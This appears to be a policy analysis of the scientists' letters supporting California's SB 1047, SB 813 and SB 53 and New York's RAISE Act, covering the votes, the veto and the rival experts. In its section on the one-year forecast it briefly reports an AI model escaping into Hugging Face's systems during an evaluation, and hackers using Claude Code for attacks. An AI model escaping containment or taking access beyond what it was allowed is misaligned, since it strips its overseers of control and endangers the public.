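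This last argument works for liability but not for compliance costs. A company that is certain its model cannot cause a catastrophe loses nothing by accepting liability for one, but it still has to write the protocol, run the tests and pay the auditor. The July text also required a senior officer to describe the possible harms under penalty of perjury, and a16z expected lawyers to respond by drawing up long, defensive lists of risks. The professors' reply became stronger after 15 August, when the amendments removed the perjury penalty and limited fines to cases of harm or imminent danger.

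Otherwise the professors relied mostly on their authority. They cited no experiments and did not say what probability they meant by "probable". Wiener was more specific in writing to Lofgren. He wrote that the bill was aimed at new pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, whatever one thought about "Terminator" scenarios. He quoted an expert who had intensively tested a model for help with biological weapons and found that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Anthropic gave a timescale similar to the professors', warning that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

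R Street's coalition called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. It also cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. Neither point rebuts the bill's supporters, because a law meant to prevent a first catastrophe has to be passed before one happens, and a terrorist could misuse a model's existing capabilities.

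### The one-year forecast

The professors' forecast that striking out the bill's basic measures would look more clearly mistaken "within a year" gave them until August 2025.

Evidence about biological risk came in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. It had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own safety framework, also as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that month that a frontier model could "help cure disease or design the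 next pandemic". The committee had supported SB 1047 the year before, so its statement is weak evidence that events had changed anyone's mind.

The strongest evidence about cyberattacks and autonomous agents came after the deadline. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations. A few of the attacks succeeded. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its model had escaped into Hugging Face's systems. The professors had warned about both cyberattacks and agents acting without human direction. These reports make it hard to call the underlying capabilities science fiction, although neither incident came near the bill's definition of critical harm.

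It is harder to say whether the veto was a mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI applied their 2025 safeguards voluntarily, so a defender of the veto can argue that developers responded to the danger without a statute. The professors had already argued in their letter that companies have "massive incentives" to neglect precautions and that the public should not have to depend on promises. Both arguments fit the evidence, because nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved under SB 1047.

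The bill might have had only a limited effect on the 2026 escape. Under the final text, the main checks on a finished model applied before a developer used it for anything beyond training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI's model escaped during an evaluation. The company would already have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a shutdown capability, and if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, it would have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours. Those duties might have helped, but the bill's pre-release assessment might not have come in time.

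### Were the weaker claims further from the signatories' expertise?

The table sorts the main claims by subject and by how close they were to the signatories' own work. "Untestable" means that whether a claim held up depends on a law that never took effect, or on a value judgement.

| Claim | Kind | Nearest expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are not science fiction | Technical | The three scientists' | Borne out on capabilities |
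| Rejecting the bill will look more mistaken within a year | Technical and political | The scientists', on capabilities only | Borne out on capabilities; otherwise untestable |
| No licence, prior permission or strict liability | Legal | Lessig's | Borne out |
| Only models costing over $100 million | Legal | Lessig's | Wrong about the cost of fine-tuning |
| Less restrictive than European and Chinese rules | Legal | Partly Lessig's | Borne out on breadth; doubtful on some frontier duties |
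| Fewer regulations than sandwich shops | Legal | Partly Lessig's | Borne out when written |
| Large companies will not leave | Economic | None | Untestable |
| Safety checks will raise public confidence in AI | Economic | None | Untestable |
| The states must act because Congress is gridlocked | Political | Partly Lessig's | Borne out so far |
| The bill is the "bare minimum" | Political | None | Untestable |

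The claims furthest from the signatories' expertise were mostly untestable rather than wrong. The signatories made one clear error, which was legal, and Lessig could have caught it by reading the definition of a covered model. The claim about Congress had little to do with computer science, but it has held up well. California and New York have passed frontier-AI laws, while even the federal whistleblower bill has stalled. The scientists did best on the capabilities of future systems, but they overlooked how hard it is to guard against fine-tuning, a problem they were better placed to see than almost anyone.

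The four professors' accuracy tracked their expertise more closely than their confidence did. They admitted uncertainty about the form and timing of AI's dangers, the subject the three scientists among them knew best. Yet they called their opponents' claims about business and jobs "false", although none of the four had special authority on those subjects.

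## Rival experts, the legislature's vote and the governor's veto

Fei-Fei Li attacked SB 1047 in Fortune on 6 August 2024, the day before the four professors sent their letter. Li is a Stanford computer science professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep-learning boom. Over the next eight weeks, both sides gathered public supporters.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
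| 6 August | Li publishes her op-ed against the bill |
| 7 August | The four professors write in support; Representative Zoe Lofgren writes to Senator Wiener in opposition; the Assembly's Appropriations Committee postpones its decision |
| 8 August | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face ask Wiener for changes |
| 11 August | Wiener answers Lofgren |
| 15 August | Bengio replies to Li; eight House Democrats ask Newsom for a veto; the committee passes the bill with amendments |
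| 19 and 22 August | The Assembly writes amendments into the text |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes the bill |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes |
| Early September | A larger group of academics, including Lessig, supports the bill |
| 9 September | The bill reaches Newsom; about 120 current and former AI company employees support it |
| 16 September | A veto letter from academics and start-ups has 228 entries |
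| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill |

### Li's objections and Bengio's reply

Li (2024) wrote in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...* that she favoured AI legislation but that this bill would hurt universities, the public sector and small companies most. She objected that it would make a model's original developer liable when somebody else misused the model. She argued that no developer could predict every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs".

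She was partly right. The original developer did have to guard against dangerous copies that other people had modified, which is technically very hard. But developers had to deal only with unreasonable risks of catastrophe, not foresee every use. The bill also did not cover budding coders, because they do not train models costing $100 million.

Li also worried about open-source models. She wrote that the bill required a "kill switch" in every model above a certain size, and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted. Bengio (2024) replied in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their own control. On 15 August, the bill limited the duty this way for modified copies, but did not clearly do so for the original model. The amendments added that limit, so Bengio's description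 fit the final bill better than the version then before the Assembly.

Bengio added that he had supported open source all his life but did not think it was good in every circumstance. He gave the example of an open model that people were using to generate child pornography on a massive scale. Its developer had forbidden illegal uses but, as with any open release, could not take the model back. SB 1047 would not have covered this harm, because it did not meet the bill's definition of a "critical harm".

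Li conceded that university models were then too small to fall under the bill, but feared it would cover them if governments began to fund academic computing properly. Her better argument was that students and researchers depend on open models built by companies, and would lose them if companies stopped publishing. Bengio did not answer this point, and neither offered evidence about whether a company such as Meta would have stopped.

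Li called the bill's threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She described the threshold as either a certain amount of computing power or a cost of $100 million, but a newly trained model had to exceed both. Bengio, like the four professors, overlooked fine-tuning and wrongly told readers that the bill covered only models costing over $100 million. He also praised the bill for relying on companies' own risk assessments, then wrote in the next paragraph that corporations must not "grade their own homework".

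### What the amendments conceded

Bengio wrote that he hoped "additional key amendments" would meet some of industry's concerns. Fortune published his article on the morning of the day the committee adopted the amendments, with a note disclosing that Wiener's office had facilitated the piece. He probably had these amendments in mind when he wrote it.

The amendments addressed most of Li's complaint about the kill switch and part of her complaint about liability. Developers now owed only reasonable care. Tech Policy Press's list of major changes includes a new threshold to protect start-ups that fine-tune open models. Wiener kept the size threshold for new models, and the bill still did not cover bias or deepfakes.

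The amendments made the bill worse for universities. Earlier versions told a state department to hire consultants to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that the final bill called only for a consortium to draw up a framework for the cluster, and only if the legislature provided money. In a letter urging a veto, which NetChoice (2024) also published, eight business and policy groups complained that CalCompute might never exist. Their complaint was fair, yet Wiener's office kept telling the press that the bill would "establish" the cluster. Li's argument about academic research was therefore stronger at the end of August than when she made it.

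### The rival lists

| List | Position | Size | Subject its members knew best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four professors | For | 4 | AI capabilities and, for Lessig, law |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Wanted changes | 3 organisations | Open-source development |
| House Democrats from California | Against | 8 | Federal AI policy |
| Business and policy groups | Against | 8 organisations | Compliance costs |
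| Academic researchers | For | Over 70, by the sponsors' count | AI research |
| AI company employees | For | About 120 | Safety testing inside the companies |
| Academics and start-ups | Against | 228 entries | Start-ups and open research |

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener a week before the amendments. They supported responsible development and asked for improvements so that the bill would not harm the open-source community. All three had a direct stake in open source. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI trains open models, and Hugging Face hosts models for download.

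Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote to Wiener that she rarely gave the state legislature her views but had not expected the bill to move so quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). CalChamber (2024), the news service of California's Chamber of Commerce, summarised her objections two days later. She thought the science of AI safety was in its infancy and the bill too concerned with hypothetical existential risks. She also wrote that the bill would make companies follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not yet produced. The bill's supporters replied to House Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not require companies to follow NIST's guidance, and that NIST had released detailed recommendations in July.

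On 15 August Lofgren and seven colleagues, among them Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom for a veto. Government Technology reported that they saw unnecessary risks for the economy "with very little public safety benefit". The new text appeared four days later, so they can hardly have been judging it. Lofgren and Eshoo then wrote to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's Speaker. In that letter, also on the House Science Committee Democrats' site, they cited their work on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That experience qualified them to describe what Washington was doing about AI, but gave them less authority on whether catastrophic risks were hypothetical.

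The AI company employees, who had first-hand knowledge that few outsiders shared, stated that it was "feasible and appropriate" for their companies to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm. Axios reported that the signatories included Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI. The academics who had written the week before made a more modest claim than the four professors. They admitted that the bill did not address every risk and called it a "solid step forward", which is easier to defend than the professors' "bare minimum".

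The opponents had the longest list of signatories. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) had 228 numbered entries in mid-September, although at least four people appear twice. Ten signatories listed a university teaching post, including Yann LeCun of New York University, Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Many of the others were founders, executives, investors or engineers. The letter was a few sentences long and asked for laws "grounded in evidence".

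The comments beneath it are good evidence that many start-ups feared the bill. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote that the company had already begun moving its offices out of California. He had a reason to say so, since he was asking for a veto, but his claim was more concrete than anything the four professors had offered when they called such predictions false.

These people were not a representative sample, so the totals cannot show what most AI researchers thought. They do show that researchers disagreed. Employees of the leading companies did too, since Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI signed the veto letter. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cited a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety a higher priority, but a researcher could want that and still oppose SB 1047.

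### Who cited whom

Senator Scott Wiener's office relied on Hinton and Bengio by name. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, its release on the vote of 28 August, again promoted the two men's standing and quoted Hinton's wish for "legislation with real teeth". The office's release after the veto repeated the quotation. The August release also stated that Bengio had published his op-ed "today", older wording that staff had reused without checking. Neither release named Russell or Lessig.

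Opponents more often cited politicians. In a statement copied on the Longterm Wiki, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She cited Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, as well as Li's opposition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom. The eight business and policy groups quoted the eight House Democrats and mentioned academics at leading universities who opposed the bill.

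These citations helped the business groups because a Democratic governor could discount a complaint about regulation more easily when it came from a trade association than when it came from Pelosi and eight members of his party's delegation. Wiener and a majority of legislators sided with the scientists who supported the bill, but none of the scientists' political allies had Pelosi's standing with Newsom.

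### Alleged conflicts of interest

Li had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). The start-up's investors included a16z, one of the bill's most vocal opponents. Fortune's note on her August op-ed described her as a computer scientist known as the "Godmother of AI" but did not mention World Labs.

Readers should have had that information. But World Labs would have had to spend over two-fifths of the $230 million on one training run to have a covered model of its own, so its interest in open models and its ties to a16z matter more. They are reasons to check Li's claims against the bill. Some of those claims were sound and others were exaggerated.

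The opponents had a similar complaint about Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Its sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, and Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools. Critics argued that mandatory testing and audits would bring it customers. One signatory of the veto letter wrote that supporters had "set up their own companies to benefit from it". In response, Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to make a similar sacrifice. Giving up the stake removed his direct financial interest. The charge had never applied to the four professors.

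LeCun signed the veto letter as a New York University professor, although he was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, which published open models. Bengio's help from Wiener's office involved no money, but it showed readers that he was working with the bill's author. After the veto, the sponsors offered Bengio, Lessig and Russell for interviews in the same press release as the actors Mark Ruffalo and Sean Astin. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) also grouped the academics with unions and more than 180 artists, so anyone who distrusted the campaign could now see the scientists as part of it.

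### The votes

Published counts of the Assembly vote differ. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), gives 48 to 16. Wiener's office announced 49 to 15, and Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported 41 to 9. Engadget's figures may come from a tally taken before every member had voted.

| Vote in 2024 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
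| Senate, 21 May | 32 | 1 |
| Assembly privacy committee, 18 June | 8 | 0 |
| Assembly judiciary committee, 2 July | 9 | 1 |
| Assembly appropriations committee, 15 August | 11 | 3 |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48 | 16 |
| Senate, on the amended bill, 29 August | 30 | 9 |

The other figures come from the California Legislature's history of the bill. The Senate's votes allow the best comparison because it voted twice. Opposition there grew from one senator to nine, even though Wiener had softened the bill between the two votes. The professors' letter did not stop that growth, and nobody can tell from the totals whether the letter slowed it.

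In the Assembly, 46 Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill, and seven Democrats and nine Republicans voted against it. Fifteen members did not vote. Two were ill, but the other thirteen had answered the roll call that morning. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly however many members take part, so not voting had the same effect as voting no. Speaker Rivas, who had heard from both the four professors and Lofgren, voted for the bill. The journal records no reasons for anyone's vote.

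Overriding the governor's veto required two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had won 48.

### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

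Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. The two objections are compatible, since a law based on how people use AI could cover small dangerous systems and spare large harmless ones. But such a law would not deal well with the danger that SB 1047 addressed, because a general model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer intended. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also disputed Newsom's description of its requirements, writing in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that developers mostly had to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

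Newsom accepted more of the professors' case than the veto suggests. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. This was close to the professors' argument about gridlock and contrary to the position of Lofgren, who said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the federal government should handle the matter.

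Newsom's veto message includes Li's complaints that the threshold was a poor guide to danger and that the bill neglected present harms. It omits open source, kill switches and developers' liability for other people's misuse, which had filled most of her article. Lofgren's influence is easier to detect. CalChamber's summary of her August letter and Newsom's message both contain the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom's staff may have worked from her letter, although officials in Washington could have used the same words elsewhere.

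Newsom also wrote that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and that the bill lacked an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI experts had helped to craft it. He appealed to the experts' authority rather than giving evidence, and the four professors had cited no experiments either. But Newsom was no more rigorous, since he gave no evidence that small models were as dangerous as large ones.

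### Li, Cuéllar and Chayes

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes would help California develop safeguards for AI. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was dean of Berkeley's college of computing. Fortune reported that Li would lead the group. In 2025 they produced a report that helped shape SB 53.

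None of the four professors was on the list. Hinton and Bengio lived in Canada, but Russell taught at Berkeley and would have been an obvious candidate. Newsom may have wanted people who had not supported the bill he was rejecting. If so, Russell lost some influence with Newsom by endorsing the bill, though Newsom could still have trusted his scientific judgement.

Even so, the appointment fits poorly with the depletion hypothesis. Newsom chose Li although she too had publicly taken a side on a specific bill, made legal and economic claims outside her field and got part of the bill's text wrong. For him, advocacy alone did not disqualify a scientist, and the side she had taken probably mattered more.

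### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom said he vetoed the bill because of its design, but that cannot be the whole explanation. SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles out models by the computing power used to train them, so he evidently could accept a size threshold when the duties attached to it were lighter. Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while the text could still be changed. Newsom's silence during that time proves little, because Government Technology had reported that he generally does not comment on pending bills.

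Business opposition fits that pattern better. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) described an "eclectic mix of critics" that ranged from Google to Mozilla and the eight House Democrats. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry". Technology investors are also major donors to California's Democrats. Newsom opened his message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. But no public document shows that a donation or a private meeting changed his decision. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days, so he was not opposed to all regulation of the industry, though those bills dealt with specific uses of AI and probably worried the largest developers less.

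Disagreement among experts explains less of the veto by itself, because legislators had heard the same disagreement and passed the bill. But it did make the veto easier to defend. If Li, LeCun and the Berkeley and Stanford professors had all supported SB 1047, Newsom would have had to reject a united field. Instead, he could accept Hinton and Bengio's warning, side with other scientists on the remedy and still claim to be following the science. Most likely, pressure from business and Congress gave him a reason to veto the bill, and the split among researchers made doing so less politically damaging.

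### What the professors' letter can have changed

The letter probably did not produce the August amendments. The professors had asked for support, not changes, and the amendments mostly addressed concerns from companies and open-source developers. There is also no sign that the letter changed particular votes. Wiener's staff valued Hinton's and Bengio's names enough to repeat them at each stage, but they quoted Hinton's separate statement and Bengio's op-ed, so they did not depend on the joint letter for this.

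In September 2023, eleven months before the professors wrote to him, Newsom ordered state agencies to analyse AI's threats to California's critical infrastructure. His agreement that the danger was real may therefore not have been a result of their letter.

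## The 2025 letters: SB 813, the RAISE Act and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill that the four professors had supported in their letter. In 2025 some or all of them supported three more state bills: SB 813 and SB 53 in California, and the RAISE Act in New York. All three are now law, but the final versions of SB 813 and the RAISE Act leave out much of what the scientists had endorsed.

### How SB 813 was meant to work

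Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let private organisations set safety standards for AI. The text of 26 March 2025, current when the scientists signed, called them multistakeholder regulatory organisations, or MROs. Applicants would have had to give California's Attorney General a plan for auditing developers, dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and withdrawing certificates from systems that fell short. The Attorney General could accredit an applicant for three years after weighing its plan, its staff's qualifications and its independence from the AI industry.

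The scheme was voluntary. Developers that joined had to satisfy an MRO that they were exercising "heightened care" and following best practice. In return, if a certified system injured somebody or damaged property, the developer could defeat the claim in court by showing that the system was certified at the time, even if the developer had been careless. Only intentional misconduct was excluded. Companies that merely used a certified system could rely on the same defence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

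The bill also covered much more than SB 1047. Any AI model or application could receive a certificate, including a companion chatbot or the software in a driverless car.

### The letter of 17 April 2025

Twenty-one people signed the letter that Fathom (2025) published, with Hinton listed first. Bengio, Russell and Lessig also signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who has long argued for licensed private regulators, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

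The signatories argued that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for ordinary government agencies to regulate it well. They said independent experts could revise their standards as the technology changed, and legal protection would give developers a reason to join. They wrote that they all agreed SB 813 was "the most responsive, well-designed model yet".

The argument about speed is good, since a legislature may need a year or more to change a technical rule. The letter was less reliable about the bill's contents. The signatories wrote that developers would receive "certain legal protections", which the Judiciary Committee's analysis described as near-total immunity. They also wrote that industry leaders would help make up the MROs, although the bill required the Attorney General to assess each applicant's independence from industry. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill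 partly because it thought the bill would exclude industry.

The signatories also promised that the private experts would remain accountable to government. The Attorney General could refuse or revoke an accreditation but not modify an MRO's plan, and each MRO would audit its own independence and report the result. The signatories called the framework both the first of its kind and "built upon proven regulatory models", without naming any.

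Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become an MRO. It told the committee that only a handful of organisations, itself included, were likely to qualify. Three consumer and child-advocacy groups doubted that any other organisation in the country could meet the requirements. Critics had complained the year before that Dan Hendrycks stood to gain from SB 1047, but this time the possible beneficiary had also published the letter. Nothing suggests that Hinton, Bengio, Russell or Lessig stood to gain, but the letter to lawmakers did not mention that Fathom hoped to become an MRO.

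### Objections to the legal protection

The committee's analysts called having independent experts check AI systems "a strong policy aim", but they objected to rewarding certification with protection from lawsuits. In one of their examples, a company buys certified software for its driverless cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer. The MRO might lose its accreditation, but the family would receive nothing.

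The analysts also thought that immunity would make companies less careful. A company that might have to pay for negligence has a reason to keep looking for faults after its product goes on sale. Under SB 813, a company that looked too closely might create evidence that it had caused harm knowingly, so it would have been safer not to look. MROs would also compete for developers' business, and the easiest way to win it would be to relax their standards.

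The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that the protection was also unnecessary because courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards when deciding whether it had acted reasonably. A company that met demanding standards would therefore usually do well in court, and immunity would mainly help companies certified under weak ones. This is the most damaging objection because it applies even if most MROs do their work well.

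Technology trade groups opposed the bill for different reasons. TechNet wanted California to rely on established international standards bodies, and the Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "significant harm" were too vague. At the April hearing the only registered supporters were Fathom and the 21 individuals.

McNerney gave up the immunity. The amended bill instead created a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court would assume that a certified developer had taken due care until someone produced evidence to the contrary. He also agreed to have the Attorney General write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs. The committee then passed the bill 10–0 on 29 April, twelve days after the scientists' letter.

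The committee's analysis is also evidence about the signatories' credibility with decision-makers. To explain why AI needed regulation, its staff reprinted two paragraphs of the 2023 pause letter and named Russell first among the signatories. They then quoted the new letter and recommended against the main bargain it supported. At least in this document, officials used an earlier warning by one of the same people despite the doubtful endorsement. This is one analysis, written within days of the endorsement, so it cannot rule out a slower loss of trust.

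### Did SB 813 contradict SB 1047?

Eight months earlier, the same four men had backed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to guard against catastrophe. SB 813 would have made certification voluntary and shielded certified developers from liability for negligence. The Judiciary Committee called the bill "the very opposite approach". Its standards would in effect have been a maximum rather than the minimum SB 1047 set, because a developer would have gained little by doing more than it needed to keep its certificate.

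The two endorsements conflict most clearly over incentives. In 2024 the professors wrote that AI companies had strong reasons to neglect precautions and should be accountable for the risks they took. The threat of a lawsuit is one of the main pressures on companies to take precautions, and SB 813 would have removed that threat for certified systems.

The 21 signatories did not defend the change, though they could have, and they did not discuss what injured people would give up. A negligence claim protects people poorly against a catastrophe, because the money comes after the harm and the developer may not have enough of it. Regular inspection by competent outsiders might prevent more deaths. It would also fit the professors' own warning about Boeing better than the self-assessment they had praised in SB 1047.

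The endorsement might instead have been a second-best choice, since a voluntary scheme may have looked like the most Newsom would accept after the veto. The timing fits this explanation, but the wording does not, because people settling for less do not usually call it the best-designed model yet. The professors had also called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation, and a scheme that any developer could decline must fall below that.

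The most likely explanation is that they were willing to support almost any workable rule. The signatories acknowledged that they might disagree about what further policies AI required, and a text that had to satisfy 21 people was unlikely to dwell on the bill's drawbacks. Later in 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported SB 53, which contained no legal shield. Their praise was inconsistent, so an official who had read both letters would have known that the four consistently wanted regulation but learned little from them about which kind works.

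### What California enacted in 2026

The California Senate Appropriations Committee stopped SB 813 on 23 May 2025, and the bill made no further progress that year. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives no reason. The committee had warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) of unknown but potentially significant costs for the state's Department of Justice.

McNerney revived the bill in January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7. By June it proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards for private auditors to apply, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have enough expertise in medicine, transport, finance and every other use of AI. McNerney removed the commission and its standards on 24 August. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the change but still opposed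 the bill in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). On 30 August the Assembly passed the remaining bill by 67 votes to 6.

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organisations". These organisations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

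That clause puts certified developers in roughly the legal position the Consumer Attorneys had said they were already in. The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits in case a court asks about them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, although it belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed them.

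The scientists had endorsed legal protection for developers in exchange for certification, but California enacted neither part as they had described it. The state will recognise expert auditors but gives developers no legal protection for using them. It is also unclear whether the four still supported the bill by then, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed "4 Academics" among the supporters in July but did not name them.

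Later events have given more support to their confidence in outside verification. Illinois has passed a frontier-model law requiring the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year. A federal draft bill would have government-licensed organisations, also called independent verification organisations, check large developers twice a year. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models. All three make outside checks compulsory, so they are closer to SB 1047's annual audit than to the voluntary scheme in the April letter.

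### The California Report and SB 53

Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, the experts Newsom had turned to after the veto, published a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in March 2025 and the final version in June. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of dangerous incidents. They did not back a particular bill.

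Two senators used the report to support very different bills. Senator Jerry McNerney's office cited its call for transparency and third-party assessments when announcing SB 813. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he rewrote it based on the report, adding requirements that frontier developers publish their safety practices and report incidents. Unlike in 2024, Wiener could now draw on recommendations from experts whom Newsom himself had chosen, including the best-known academic critic of SB 1047.

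SB 53 covers the same kind of model as SB 1047 but asks much less of the company that builds it.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and companies | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations; strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
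| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown capability | Compulsory | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases |

Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own safety methods but must follow the framework it publishes. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, which matters because an AI system can escape or help with dangerous work before its public release. California Governor's Office (2025) says that the public can report possible incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that the Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law.

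The change addressed two of Li's main complaints about SB 1047, since SB 53 contains no "kill switch" and does not make a developer guard against copies that other people have modified. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, though Li had called SB 1047's threshold arbitrary. An earlier version would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. Legislators dropped that clause, even though the California Report had favoured outside assessment.

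Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, describe the result as "trust but verify" in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*. But the law provides less for verification than for trust. As they acknowledge, officials have no framework for analysing the incident reports they receive, and it is unclear what officials should do with companies' risk reports. Cuéllar headed the endowment, so the analysts' generally favourable view of the law deserves some caution.

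Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported SB 53 only in separate statements, which exposed them to less criticism than the SB 1047 letter had. A quotation of a sentence or two leaves little room for mistakes about thresholds or foreign laws, but it also contains little argument for an official to use.

SB 53 also falls well below what the professors had called the "bare minimum" in 2024, so the scientists evidently preferred a modest law to another veto. A legislator could reasonably take this into account when a scientist next calls a bill the minimum needed.

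### New York's RAISE Act

On 12 June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had kept much more of SB 1047's approach. The bill covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. If a company's own tests showed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the company could not release it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* named Hinton among the bill's prominent supporters. Nearly 40 experts wrote in its favour that July, before Governor Kathy Hochul began to negotiate changes, so they were endorsing the strict version.

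Opponents had begun writing in May, when R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) conveyed a coalition's "profound concerns" to legislative leaders. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers and researchers, warned that the bill would weaken New York as a centre of AI innovation. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), sent to Hochul for the technology trade association NetChoice, objected that the bill would add to a patchwork of state rules and place liability on developers when it belonged elsewhere. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, said that no urgency had been demonstrated.

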